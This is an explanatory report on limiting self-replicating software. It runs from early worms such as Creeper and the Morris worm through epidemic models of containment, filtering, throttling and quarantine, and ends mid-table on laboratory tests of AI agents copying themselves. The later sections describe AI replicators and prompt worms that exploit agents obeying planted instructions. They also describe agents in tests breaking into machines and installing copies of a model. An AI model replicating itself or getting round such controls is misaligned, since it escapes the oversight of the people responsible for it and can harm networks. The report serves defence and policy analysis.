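# Limiting the copying and spread of self-replicating software: network controls, policy proposals and their enforcement

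## What self-replicating software is and where its spread can be limited

Self-replicating software is a program that makes working copies of itself on other machines without a person starting each copy. Engineers built the first such programs in the early 1970s as demonstrations. A graduate student released one on the internet in 1988, criminals have used them since, and in 2026 laboratory tests showed AI agents copying themselves too. Limits on copying can be built into the software, the network or the machines, or set by law, and which of them can work depends a good deal on the kind of program.

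The two familiar kinds of self-replicating software are viruses and worms. A virus attaches itself to another program or file and usually needs a person to pass it on, for example by opening an attachment. A worm is malware (software written to trespass or do harm) that copies itself over a network and needs no host program. The distinction matters to defenders mainly because of speed. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) point out in *Internet Quarantine* that because worms spread without human action, they infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than traditional viruses, while cures arrive no faster than before. A botnet is a group of compromised machines under common control. A worm can assemble a botnet, but cutting off the botnet's controller will not stop the worm from spreading if it can spread without commands.

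### From Creeper to the Morris worm

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. It moved between computers on the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, to demonstrate that a program could travel to a less busy machine or to the data it needed. Ray Tomlinson altered it so that it sometimes copied itself as well as moving. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson recalled that the operators of the other machines were collaborators, that no more than 28 machines could have received it, and that it caused no problems. But he saw that a bug could keep such a program from noticing that it had already visited a site, and it would then copy itself forever. That possibility led to Reaper, a second program that travelled the network and shut down copies of Creeper.

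The name "worm" comes from a "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, borrowed it for programs that ran on idle office computers at night. *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms that tested network connections on as many as 120 machines, computed the frames of an animation, and placed wake-up calls by telephone. A running copy checked whether another machine was idle and, if it was, sent it a request to restart and load the worm over the network. By design, no machine could seize another. Each copy also carried the number of machines the worm was meant to occupy, and none contained the code needed to write to a user's disk.

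Shoch and Hupp lost control of a small worm they had left running overnight, and found dozens of machines dead in the morning. They guessed that one copy had become corrupted and crashed every machine it was loaded onto, so the worm remained short of its target number and kept searching for another machine. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, but the two had built in an emergency stop, a special message that told every copy to halt. The message stopped the worm, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed. They later added a separate "worm watcher" program that could shut down any worm growing past set limits.

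On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm without permission to expose weak security on the internet. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. The worm got in through flaws in two common network programs, guessable passwords, and settings that let a user of one machine into another without a password. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted only one copy on each machine, so the worm checked for an existing copy before installing itself. He feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven even if the machine reported an existing copy. He underestimated how often the check would take place, and copies piled up until machines crashed. Morris and a friend then sent out anonymous instructions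 for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

The usual estimate that the worm infected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet is uncertain. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, the figure reportedly came from MIT's estimate that a tenth of its own machines were infected, which someone then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who polled users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely.

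Morris was the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, according to *1988 Morris worm internet's first cyberattack*, a history page from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The trial court gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage. The Second Circuit held that intent to enter computers without authorisation was enough, and its ruling did not depend on whether the program copied itself.

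The outbreak also led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). A confidential memo to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a team on call around the clock, and Communications of the ACM dates CERT's creation to November 14, less than two weeks after the outbreak. DARPA (1988) announced the team a month later, arguing that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house and that an organised community of experts was needed. CERT began with a five-person coordination centre and more than 100 specialists on call. GAO observed that CERT had no authority over anyone and could only make recommendations.

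### What an AI agent needs in order to spread

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computers over many steps, such as by running commands, reading files and sending messages. The trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Running a model to get output is called inference, and for a capable model it takes far more memory and processing power than an ordinary worm uses. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API).

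An agent that spreads needs a source of inference. A weight-based replicator carries or downloads its own weights and runs them on the machines it takes over. The weights of a capable model take up many gigabytes, and only machines with enough memory and suitable processors can run them. Because the replicator does not rely on a company's continued service, the model's developer cannot stop it by cutting off access.

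An API-based replicator relies on someone else's model service for every decision, using a paid or stolen account. It consists of little more than a small program and the account's credentials, so it fits on almost any connected machine. The service's provider can inspect its requests and close the account.

A prompt worm is text that makes one AI agent pass the same text on to others, for instance in an email or a shared document. It carries no model weights or credentials and relies entirely on agents that people have already installed. To spread, it needs the models behind those agents to follow instructions buried in what they read, and the agents to have permission to send messages unsupervised.

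A replicator can combine these types, for example by running its weights on a few powerful machines and directing lighter copies elsewhere. The shortage of suitable hardware would then constrain it less than the size of its weights file suggests.

### The replication cycle and who can interrupt it

All self-replicating programs take the same steps to spread from one machine to the next, and different parties can block each step.

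| Step | What has to happen | Who could block it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The program finds another machine and a path to it | Network operators, by filtering traffic and by segmentation (dividing a network so that access to one part does not open the rest); device owners, by keeping machines off the open internet |
| Gain entry | It obtains permission, a password or a way through a flaw | Device makers, by fixing flaws and shipping no default passwords; device owners, by installing the fixes; model developers, by training models to refuse break-ins and to ignore planted instructions |
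| Copy | The program, and for a weight-based replicator the weights, arrive on the new machine | Network operators and device owners, by egress filtering (restricting what a machine may send out); model developers, by guarding unreleased weights |
| Run | The copy gets processor time and, if it is an AI agent, inference | Computing providers, by checking who rents their machines; model developers, by closing abused accounts; device makers, by letting only approved software start |
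| Persist | The copy survives restarts and clean-ups | Device owners, by wiping and restoring; device makers, by having machines restart in a known state; computing providers, by deleting rented machines |
| Repeat | The new copy begins its own search | Network operators, by isolating infected machines; states, by seizing the servers that direct the spread and prosecuting the people behind it |

The state appears only in the last row, but it can also oblige the other parties to act at every earlier step. The model developer's control is the least secure. The developer can shape how a model behaves and, where it runs the service, decide who may use it. It loses both controls once the weights are public, because anyone can then retrain the model to behave differently and run it without the developer's service.

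In 1988 the division of labour worked badly at several of these steps. The worm's traffic looked just like legitimate traffic in transit, so network operators could cut a connection but could not filter out the worm. The computers' owners and the software vendors shared responsibility for closing the flaws. More than a month later several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes, and one told GAO that a single repair required about 12 different patches for its various machines. Many sites disconnected from the internet, which protected them in the short run but also cut them off from news about the fixes. Defenders were lucky only at the persistence step, because shutting down a computer killed the copy on it.

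No control in the table has to be perfect. An outbreak grows only if each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other before somebody removes the software. Several imperfect controls at different steps may together reduce the average to below one, as long as no single technique defeats them all.

### Prevention, treatment and containment

Moore and colleagues divide interventions against worms into prevention, treatment and containment, on the model of public health. Prevention reduces the number of vulnerable machines through better-written software and a wider variety of it, so that one flaw does not expose millions of computers. Treatment removes the worm from infected machines and repairs the flaw it used. Containment blocks traffic between infected and uninfected machines with firewalls, filters that recognise the worm's content, or blocklists of infected addresses.

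"Internet Quarantine", a 2003 paper, treats containment as the most promising defence against worms. It argues that prevention alone would not be enough because widespread flaws would persist, and the steady flow of security patches in the more than twenty years since is consistent with that view. Treatment is slow because people must write and test a repair, which takes days, and then install it, which takes longer. After the Code Red worm of 2001, it took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most affected machines. Containment can be automatic, since recognising a worm is much easier than understanding the flaw it exploits. It can also operate inside the network, at the edge of a customer's network or at an internet provider, so that it protects machines whose owners have done nothing. Containment gives people more time to repair machines, but does not itself remove infections or fix vulnerabilities.

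The first of those advantages depends on copies resembling one another. Moore and colleagues concede that a worm that kept rewriting itself could, in the extreme case, require a separate signature for every infected machine, and an AI agent that composes its own commands might come close to that. Control over large computers and rented processors is a further defence against AI replicators, because a weight-based replicator can break into many computers that are too small to run it. The 2003 scheme had little reason to consider this defence, since any machine that Code Red could enter could also run it.

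### Telling prohibited copying from ordinary copying

A law that forbade programs to copy themselves would outlaw much of modern computing. Backup software duplicates whole systems, including itself, every night. Update services push new versions of programs to millions of devices. Cloud services start additional copies of a program when traffic rises and delete them when it falls, usually without human supervision. The Arpanet also relied on similar copying. Shoch and Hupp mention that its switching computers could reload their program from a neighbour, so the program moved through the network as needed. A workable rule has to depend on the circumstances of the copying, and the early cases suggest four that matter.

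The first consideration is whether the machine's owner authorised the software, and US law already relies on this. Creeper and the Xerox worms were authorised, but the Morris worm was not. The Welchia worm of 2003 was also unauthorised, despite its good intentions, because it broke into Windows computers to install Microsoft's security updates. The limits of unauthorised access are less clear. In 1989 GAO questioned whether the term covered a virus that arrived by email, a nominally permitted route. One bill then before Congress tried to settle the matter by making it a crime for anyone who knew that a program might cause loss to pass it to someone unaware of what it did, but the bill did not restrict copying itself.

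Requiring authorisation also does not exclude an AI agent that rents its servers, because a computing provider that accepts the agent's payment has agreed to run it. A second condition is therefore that the software has a responsible operator, meaning an identifiable person or organisation that answers for every copy. An ordinary cloud service has one, whose name is on the bill. A know-your-customer check, which requires a provider to verify who is renting its computers, is meant to enforce this condition.

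A limit on the number of copies can fail if the copies enforce it by counting one another. The Xerox worms carried their limit with them and kept to it by exchanging status reports. Shoch and Hupp explain that if a cable break separated the two copies of a two-copy worm, each would stop receiving reports from the other and start a replacement, leaving four copies once the network was repaired. Defenders could cause the same failure by cutting connections to contain an outbreak. An external count, such as the worm watcher's or a cloud provider's quota, is more reliable, but it covers only the machines that the counter can monitor.

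The last condition is a working way to stop the copies. Shoch and Hupp had one that reached every copy on a single building's network. Morris had to improvise his and send it over the network that his worm had congested. A working stop mechanism must exist before the first copy runs, use a route the copies cannot block, and work on copies that have malfunctioned.

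## What mathematics and simulation show about containing a worm

Whether a worm can be contained depends largely on how fast it reaches new machines and how fast the defence reacts. Researchers have applied equations that epidemiologists developed for contagious disease to computer viruses since the early 1990s and to worms since the Code Red outbreak of 2001. The equations set a minimum standard for any limit on self-replicating software, although some of their assumptions have become less accurate.

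### Growth with no defence

The simplest version, the susceptible-infected model, covers only machines that have the flaw a worm exploits. Infected machines already run the worm, and susceptible ones do not yet. Write i for the infected share and β for the contact rate, which is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. A share 1 − i of those machines is still susceptible, so each infected machine causes β(1 − i) new infections per unit of time. Multiplying by the infected share gives the growth of the outbreak:

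di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The solution is i(t) = e^(β(t−T)) / (1 + e^(β(t−T))), where T is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Its graph is S-shaped. At first, nearly every contact reaches a susceptible machine, and the number of infections doubles every ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. Past the halfway point, growth slows because most contacts reach machines that are already infected.

The contact rate, β, depends on how a worm searches for targets. Code Red, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, tried random addresses in IPv4, the older internet addressing system, which has 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) addresses. If N of them belong to vulnerable machines and each infected machine sends r probes per second, then β = rN/2^32. Halving the number of vulnerable machines therefore slows such a worm as much as halving its probe rate.

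Moore and colleagues set N at 360,000, roughly the number of machines that Code Red infected over fourteen hours on July 19, 2001, and r at 10 probes per second. That makes β about 0.00084 per second. An infected machine takes an average of 1/β, or about 20 minutes, to find a victim, and infections double about every 14 minutes. A worm that starts on one machine reaches half of the vulnerable population in a little over four hours. With these values, the model peaks at about 4,500 new infections a minute (βN/4), compared with 2,000 in the real outbreak, so it describes a somewhat faster worm.

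The average infection curve is also a poor guide for defenders, because a few lucky hits in the first minutes compound as the worm spreads. When Moore and colleagues simulated the same outbreak 100 times, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but 80% at the 95th percentile. They judged every defence by the 95th percentile, reasoning that a system designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

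### The threshold at one

Suppose defenders blacklist infected machines, so that a time τ after a machine catches the worm, every other machine blocks its traffic. By then it has infected about βτ others, as long as most of the population is still susceptible. The outbreak grows if βτ is above 1, but dies out if βτ is below 1 because each generation of infections is smaller than the last. Blacklisting therefore works only when τ is shorter than 1/β, which is 20 minutes for Code Red, and simulation produced the same limit.

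The product βτ is the worm's reproduction number under blacklisting, meaning the average number of new infections that one infected machine causes before the defence removes it. One initial infection leads on average to 1/(1 − βτ) infections in total, including itself, so the total rises steeply as βτ approaches the threshold of 1. The average total is two machines with a reaction time of ten minutes and about 22 with a reaction time of nineteen.

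Cleaning up machines has a similar effect. Let γ be the rate at which owners remove the worm, so that a machine stays infected for 1/γ on average, and suppose for now that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

The reproduction number is now β/γ, and the infection dies out if this is below 1. If it is above 1, the infected share rises to 1 − γ/β, where new infections balance removals. If owners took a day on average to clean a machine of Code Red, the reproduction number would be about 72 and the infected share would settle at nearly 99% of vulnerable machines. To eliminate the worm by cleaning alone, they would have to clean each machine in less than 20 minutes on average. If cleaning also closes the flaw, the worm eventually runs out of machines to infect instead of settling at a constant level, but the threshold at the start of the outbreak is the same.

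Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White worked out this threshold for computer viruses at IBM. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) call the two rates a virus's birth rate and death rate. In their simulated network of 100 machines, a virus whose birth rate was five times its death rate spread until it reached a plateau, which would be 80 machines by the formula above. Another virus, with a birth rate 10% below its death rate, infected a few machines and died out.

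IBM also had field data from several hundred thousand PCs that it had monitored for six years. Fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses had turned up in a real incident. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, explain this partly by the threshold, since many viruses spread too slowly to exceed it. The successful viruses also grew more slowly than exponentially, because people mostly exchanged disks and software with the same few others. Well-protected companies had surprisingly few infected machines, which Kephart and White attribute to staff checking neighbouring machines whenever they found an infection, much as in contact tracing. These checks raise the death rate where the virus is present, and the paper proposed automating them in networks with a "kill signal".

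A change in equipment can unintentionally push a virus below the threshold. White and colleagues describe how the Brain virus of 1987 spread through PCs that started from diskettes and ran from them all day. Once most PCs started from hard disks, Brain had few chances to copy itself, and it appeared only once in IBM's sample between 1990 and 1995.

These results were encouraging because viruses then depended on people to spread them, so people could clean infected machines fast enough to keep up. Moore and colleagues object that worms spread too fast for most of the earlier work's assumptions about the threshold to hold. The threshold still exists mathematically, but manual cleaning is too slow to bring a fast worm below it.

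### Networks in which a few machines have most of the links

The equations so far assume that every machine is equally likely to contact every other. This assumption fits a worm that scans random addresses. An email virus spreads through people's contacts, and some people have far more contacts than others. A prompt worm would also spread over this kind of network.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied cleaning and reinfection on networks where the number of links varies so widely that a few hubs have enormous numbers of them. Let λ be the rate at which infection crosses a link, divided by the rate of cleaning. The standard approximation, which *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) sets out, puts the threshold at

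λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared number. If every machine has six links, the threshold is 6/36, or about 0.17. Adding a few hubs hardly changes the average, but it greatly increases the average of the squares. In an infinitely large scale-free network that second average is infinite, and the threshold is zero. A virus could then persist however slowly it spread and however quickly owners cleaned their machines.

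Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed 814 viruses reported between 1996 and 2000. The strains that lasted beyond the first two months had typical lifetimes of six to fourteen months, although antivirus software that could remove them was usually available within days or weeks. Yet each infected only a tiny share of computers. In the older models, a virus can persist at such a low level only if its spreading rate is just above the threshold, and it is implausible that this was true of all of them. On a scale-free network, persistence at a low level is normal. In their simulated network, where machines average six links, the infected share is roughly 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. At λ = 0.05, about a quarter of one percent of machines stay infected, whereas the same virus would die out on a network where every machine had exactly six links.

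A vanishing threshold does not imply a large outbreak. In practice the threshold does not quite vanish, because real networks are finite and their hubs have a limited number of links. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* puts the threshold for one such network of about 10,000 machines at only close to a tenth of its value on a network where every machine has about the same number of links. A later review, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), warns against using finite size as a reason to ignore how unevenly links are distributed.

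*Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) traces the effect to reinfection of the largest hub, which infects its many neighbours and, after being cleaned, catches the virus back from them. This can sustain an infection whenever λ exceeds one divided by the square root of the hub's number of links, or 0.01 for a hub with 10,000 links. If cleaned machines become immune, the hub cannot be reinfected, and the threshold falls to zero only on the most uneven networks. Closing the flaw while removing the infection therefore helps more on a network with hubs than the simpler model suggests.

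The formula also suggests protecting the hubs first, because this sharply reduces ⟨k²⟩ and raises the threshold, while protecting the same number of randomly chosen machines has little effect. Fred Cohen, who ran the first academic experiments with viruses, measured sharing on multi-user computers in 1984. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that a small number of users accounted for the vast majority of sharing, and that protecting them could greatly slow a virus. Several of these users came as a surprise to the main system administrator, so finding the hubs requires measurement.

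### How quickly containment has to act

In a 2003 study, Moore and colleagues used simulations to examine what any containment system would have to achieve, rather than to test a particular product. They varied the reaction time, the blocking method and the location of the filters. Reaction time included detecting the worm, telling every participant and switching on the block. They counted a defence as completely effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They chose 24 hours as a lower bound on the time motivated specialists would need to develop and distribute a fix.

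The simulations began with an ideal defence, in which every uninfected machine took part and received each warning at the same moment. Even then, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes to contain Code Red. Slightly slower systems did much worse, and with a two-hour reaction time the worm reached every vulnerable machine within the day. Moore and colleagues overstate the case when they add that, given unlimited time, any delay above 20 minutes would let the worm infect every machine. If each machine spreads the worm for a fixed time τ, the final infected share z satisfies z = 1 − e^(−βτz), where β is the infection rate. For a 30-minute delay this gives about 59%, which is still a failure in practice.

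Content filtering, which drops any traffic containing a known fragment of the worm, allowed a delay of two hours. Blacklisting allowed less time because it needs a new entry for every infected machine, so the delay starts again with each infection. With content filtering, the delay runs only once, from the first infection, because one signature covers every identical copy. In two hours, one machine infected with Code Red becomes about 400 on average, or roughly 0.1% of the vulnerable population. The margin below the 1% limit allows for outbreaks that by chance start faster than average.

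Because β is proportional to the probe rate, a worm that probes ten times faster leaves about a tenth of the time to react. At 100 probes per second, holding the worm to 10% of vulnerable machines required a reaction within 3 minutes for blacklisting and 18 minutes for content filtering. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. A procedure that waits for a person to approve each block could not reliably meet that limit. Even these figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part in containment.

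### Which networks have to filter

To drop that last assumption, Moore and colleagues modeled the internet as it was on the day of the outbreak. Its routing table listed 11,582 autonomous systems, which are networks each run by a single organization, such as an internet provider or a university. They placed 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected in the 6,378 systems they belonged to, and assumed that traffic always took the shortest route. They then compared filters at the borders of customers' networks with filters at the largest internet providers, which also carry traffic between other networks.

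| Who filters content | Share of paths between vulnerable machines that the filters cover | Machines infected by Code Red after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in 50% of systems | 56.6% | More than 10%, however fast the reaction |
| Customers in 75% of systems | 74.6% | More than 25%, with a two-hour reaction time |
| The 20 largest providers | 95.0% | A minority, with a two-hour reaction time |
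| The 40 largest providers | 98.2% | Less than 5%, with a two-hour reaction time |

A rule binding a few dozen large providers would thus have achieved more against Code Red than one binding the customers of thousands of smaller networks. It would also have been easier to supervise, although those providers operated in many countries and would all have had to act within two hours.

Even the hundred largest providers could not contain faster worms. A worm sending 100 probes per second infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines within a day, even if the providers reacted in less than a second. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3% of paths between networks that the providers did not cover. But a worm's spread depends on paths between individual machines, and by the paper's own data the providers missed 1.1% of those.

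A rough calculation shows why such a small gap is enough for a worm to spread. At 100 probes per second, an infected machine sends 8.64 million probes a day, about 680 of them to vulnerable machines. If the filters miss 0.3% of those, two get through each day, and if they miss 1.1%, seven or eight do. Either way the reproduction number exceeds 1 within a day, and reacting faster cannot help because these probes never pass a filter. Unblocked paths also cluster, so a worm that enters a poorly covered network can spread quickly inside it. At Code Red's speed, the same 1.1% gap lets through less than one successful probe per machine per day, so the same coverage works far better against a slower worm.

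Even if every system filtered traffic at its borders, the filters would cover only 99.3% of pairs of machines. The other 0.7% are pairs inside the same system, whose traffic crosses no border. Stopping a fast worm therefore also requires controls inside networks, such as segmentation or limits on the machines themselves.

### Throttling and temporary quarantine

Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* describes one such limit, which acts on outgoing connections and needs no knowledge of the particular worm. An infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently. The throttle therefore restricts only connections to new machines.

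*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003) describes a throttle that Twycross and Williamson built at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. The throttle kept a list of the five machines most recently contacted and let connections to them through at once. Other connections waited in a queue, from which the throttle released those to one destination per second. If the queue length reached 100, the throttle blocked all further connection attempts. It stopped Nimda, a worm of 2001, in a quarter of a second, after one connection had got out. It stopped a harmless test worm making 20 attempts per second in about five seconds, after five connections had got out.

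A throttle protects other machines from the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many people install it. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it, though throttling half relieved the network by cutting the worm's traffic by more than half. With three-quarters throttled, Nimda reached only about half of the machines in the same time and had still not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all. In the model, partial use achieves little because perfect throttles on a share p of machines reduce the contact rate only to β(1 − p). If owners took a day to clean each machine, three-quarters coverage would cut Code Red's reproduction number from 72 to 18, still far above 1.

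A slow worm can also stay under the rate limit. With Code Red's vulnerable population, a worm that probed one new address per second would double about every 2.3 hours and reach half of the vulnerable machines in under two days. Defenders would have far more time, but the growth would still be exponential, as Moore and colleagues note of throttling in general. A worm with a list of vulnerable machines would need few attempts. Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues acknowledge in *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense* that rate limits work much better against fast random scanning than against slow worms or worms that pick their targets from information on the infected machine. Their limiter sat at the edge of each local network and had no effect on spread inside it.

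They therefore combined rate limits with shared warnings, in which each network alerts a chosen group of others and starts filtering once it has received enough alerts. A fast worm can spread faster than the warnings, so the rate limit slows it until they arrive. In simulations with 1,000 machines, the combination did substantially better than either method alone. However, simulation cannot rule out that a better-designed worm would get past it. Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari (2005) searched every possible course of an outbreak in a very small model and found some that defeated a defence of this kind (*Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense*).

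Any automatic defence against an unknown worm also has to cope with false alarms. Keeping every suspicious machine offline until someone has inspected it would cut off many healthy machines for hours, so many administrators hesitate to automate quarantine at all. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposes blocking a suspicious machine at once and releasing it after a short time, even if nobody has inspected it. Where possible, the block covers only the type of connection that raised the alarm.

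In the main simulation of quarantine, the detector took 5 seconds on average to notice an infected machine, which was then blocked for 10 seconds. An infected machine could therefore spread the worm for only about a third of the time, and the contact rate fell to about a third. In general, the blocked share is λ₁T/(1 + λ₁T), where λ₁ is the rate of detection and T is the length of the block. For a worm modelled on Slammer, which spread in January 2003, infections would double every 30 seconds instead of every 10. Quarantine would also increase the average time defenders have to clean an infected machine and still stop the outbreak, from about 14 seconds to about 37. People cannot work at either speed, so the benefit of quarantine is a few minutes in which other automatic defences can start.

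The simulation used a rate of two false alarms per healthy machine per day, or about 150,000 a day across its 75,000 machines, far more than any security staff could inspect. If blocks are released automatically, each healthy machine loses about 20 seconds of one type of traffic a day. That would hardly matter for an office computer, but it might for a hospital system or a payment server, and the model uses the same detection rates and block times for all machines.

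### Why no detector can be perfect

All of these defences have to distinguish a worm or virus from legitimate software, and mathematics sets a limit there that better engineering cannot remove. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect others by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

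1. Suppose that a detector D can examine any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus.
2. A programmer can then write a program P that includes D and begins by running D on P itself.
3. The programmer writes P so that, if D answers "virus", P infects nothing. In that case P is not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program. In that case P is a virus, and D was wrong again.

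The detector D is wrong about the program P whichever answer it gives, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The argument has the same form as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A worm that only copies itself across a network is not a virus by Cohen's definition, but the proof also works if "infects another program" is replaced with "copies itself to another machine".

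Watching what a program does, instead of inspecting its code, has the same problem. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, which turns human-written code into a form computers can run. A compiler fits the definition of a virus only when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself. To predict its behaviour, a detector would have to assess the input, which is the original problem again. This is harder for a general-purpose AI agent, because whether it copies itself can depend on any text it reads. Cohen also showed that no program can decide in every case whether two programs are variants of the same virus, which limits how far signatures can generalise.

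The proof rules out only a detector that is never wrong about any program. A detector can still recognise any particular virus, and it can be right about nearly all the programs that people use. It can also reject some harmless programs in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. In the extreme case, a device runs only software on an approved list, so it refuses P without working out what P would do, although it still relies on whoever approved the software. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) similarly concludes that defenders should redefine the problem and aim for solutions that work well in practice. A law that required providers to block all self-replicating software and nothing else would require something impossible, whereas one that set acceptable error rates or required approval in advance would not.

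Other defences work without recognising a virus. Cohen observes that a virus can spread only as far as people share information, directly or through others. Complete isolation is therefore certain to work, and dividing users into separate groups confines a virus to one group. Less drastic policies limit how many times people can pass a file on, or record everyone who has influenced it and refuse files whose history the policy does not allow.

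Nobody knows an efficient general method for tracking exactly which information has influenced which file, so practical systems have to overestimate. They mark too much as suspect, the marks spread to other files, and the system gradually moves towards isolation. Cohen concluded that sharing and protection from viruses might be incompatible on a general-purpose system.

Cohen's remaining option was to restrict what a system can do with the information it receives. A mail program that only displays text cannot be infected by that text if the program is separate from other applications. This protection disappears when an AI agent reads the mail and can act on it.

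### Assumptions that no longer hold

The formula β = rN/2^32 assumes that a worm finds victims by trying addresses at random. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has 2^128 addresses, and a single standard local network has 2^64. A machine sending a million probes per second would need more than 580,000 years to try every address on that local network. Random scanning, the method Code Red used, is therefore useless on IPv6, although many machines still have IPv4 addresses as well. A worm can instead collect addresses from the machines it infects. Its contact rate then depends on the quality of its list, and IPv6 hardly protects against a worm with a good one. If every probe found a vulnerable machine, β would equal r, and an infected machine sending just one probe per second would infect a new machine every second.

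The rule that blacklisting must react within 1/β applies under any addressing system, and defenders have more time when the software spreads more slowly. An AI replicator's hardware needs might well mean that each copy takes a day to reach another suitable machine, in which case defenders would have a day to react instead of 20 minutes.

Encryption has made content filtering less useful. Internet providers could search for Code Red's signature because its traffic was unencrypted. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so providers can see its addresses, timing and volume but not its content. Filters that read content now have to run on the machines themselves or at the edge of a customer's network, where the operator can decrypt the traffic. This placement performed worst in the 2003 simulations. Large providers can still blacklist addresses, but blacklisting allowed only a sixth as much time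 to respond as content filtering did.

Attack code without a fixed signature has the same effect. Moore and colleagues note that content filtering performs no better than blacklisting once every infected machine needs its own signature. For AI agents that compose their own commands, the relevant limit would then be the 20 minutes for blacklisting, scaled to the agents' contact rate, rather than the two hours for content filtering. Throttling and quarantine remain more effective because they rely on the pattern of connections rather than the content.

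In 2001 the vulnerable machines were scattered over thousands of networks, but a few cloud companies now host a large share of the world's servers. Such a company can isolate or delete an infected rented machine within seconds, which no internet provider could do to the machines Code Red infected. But if one cloud hosts 30% of the vulnerable machines, then 9% of all pairs of vulnerable machines lie inside it, and traffic between them never passes through an outside provider. That is about eight times the unfiltered share that was enough to make containment by the hundred largest providers fail. Only the cloud company and its customers can filter this internal traffic.

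## Laboratory tests of AI systems that copy themselves

The equations for worm outbreaks include a contact rate, and laboratory tests provide the best evidence of that rate for AI agents. Early tests measured single steps of the replication cycle. By 2026 researchers had run complete chains in which each copy broke into the next machine and installed another copy there. Every test left out obstacles that a real network might present, so its success rate means little unless the reader knows which ones were missing.

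### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, is a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. It splits replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights out of a protected system, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for long periods. It has 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the families.

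Black and colleagues judged that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models could rent cloud servers and copy model weights that had only simple protection, but they had trouble passing know-your-customer identity checks and keeping their copies running reliably.

A model can score well on separate steps and still rarely complete the whole sequence. If it succeeds half the time at each of four steps, it completes all four in a row only about 6% of the time. Retrying failed steps raises that rate, and a real replicator could often retry, but each failure gives defenders another chance to notice it.

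*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a later report from the institute in which measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These scores are still for parts of the task.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves from start to finish without human help, and reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 could. One of the models, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. The agent had direct access to the target from the start, so the result covers the copy and run steps of the replication cycle but not gaining entry. A permission setting that kept the agent from writing files to the target, or from starting programs there, would have stopped the attempt.

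### Copying after a break-in

In its May 2026 paper, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added a break-in to the test. Each run linked two isolated compartments on a server, which behaved like separate machines. One held the agent and the other held a website with a deliberate security flaw. The agent was told to break into the website's machine, find login details there, and use them to install a full copy of a model along with the software that turns it into an agent. It did this without human help, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

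Air and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent refused the task. Counting those runs as failures changes the results for some models. In the table below, the number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Runs refused | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
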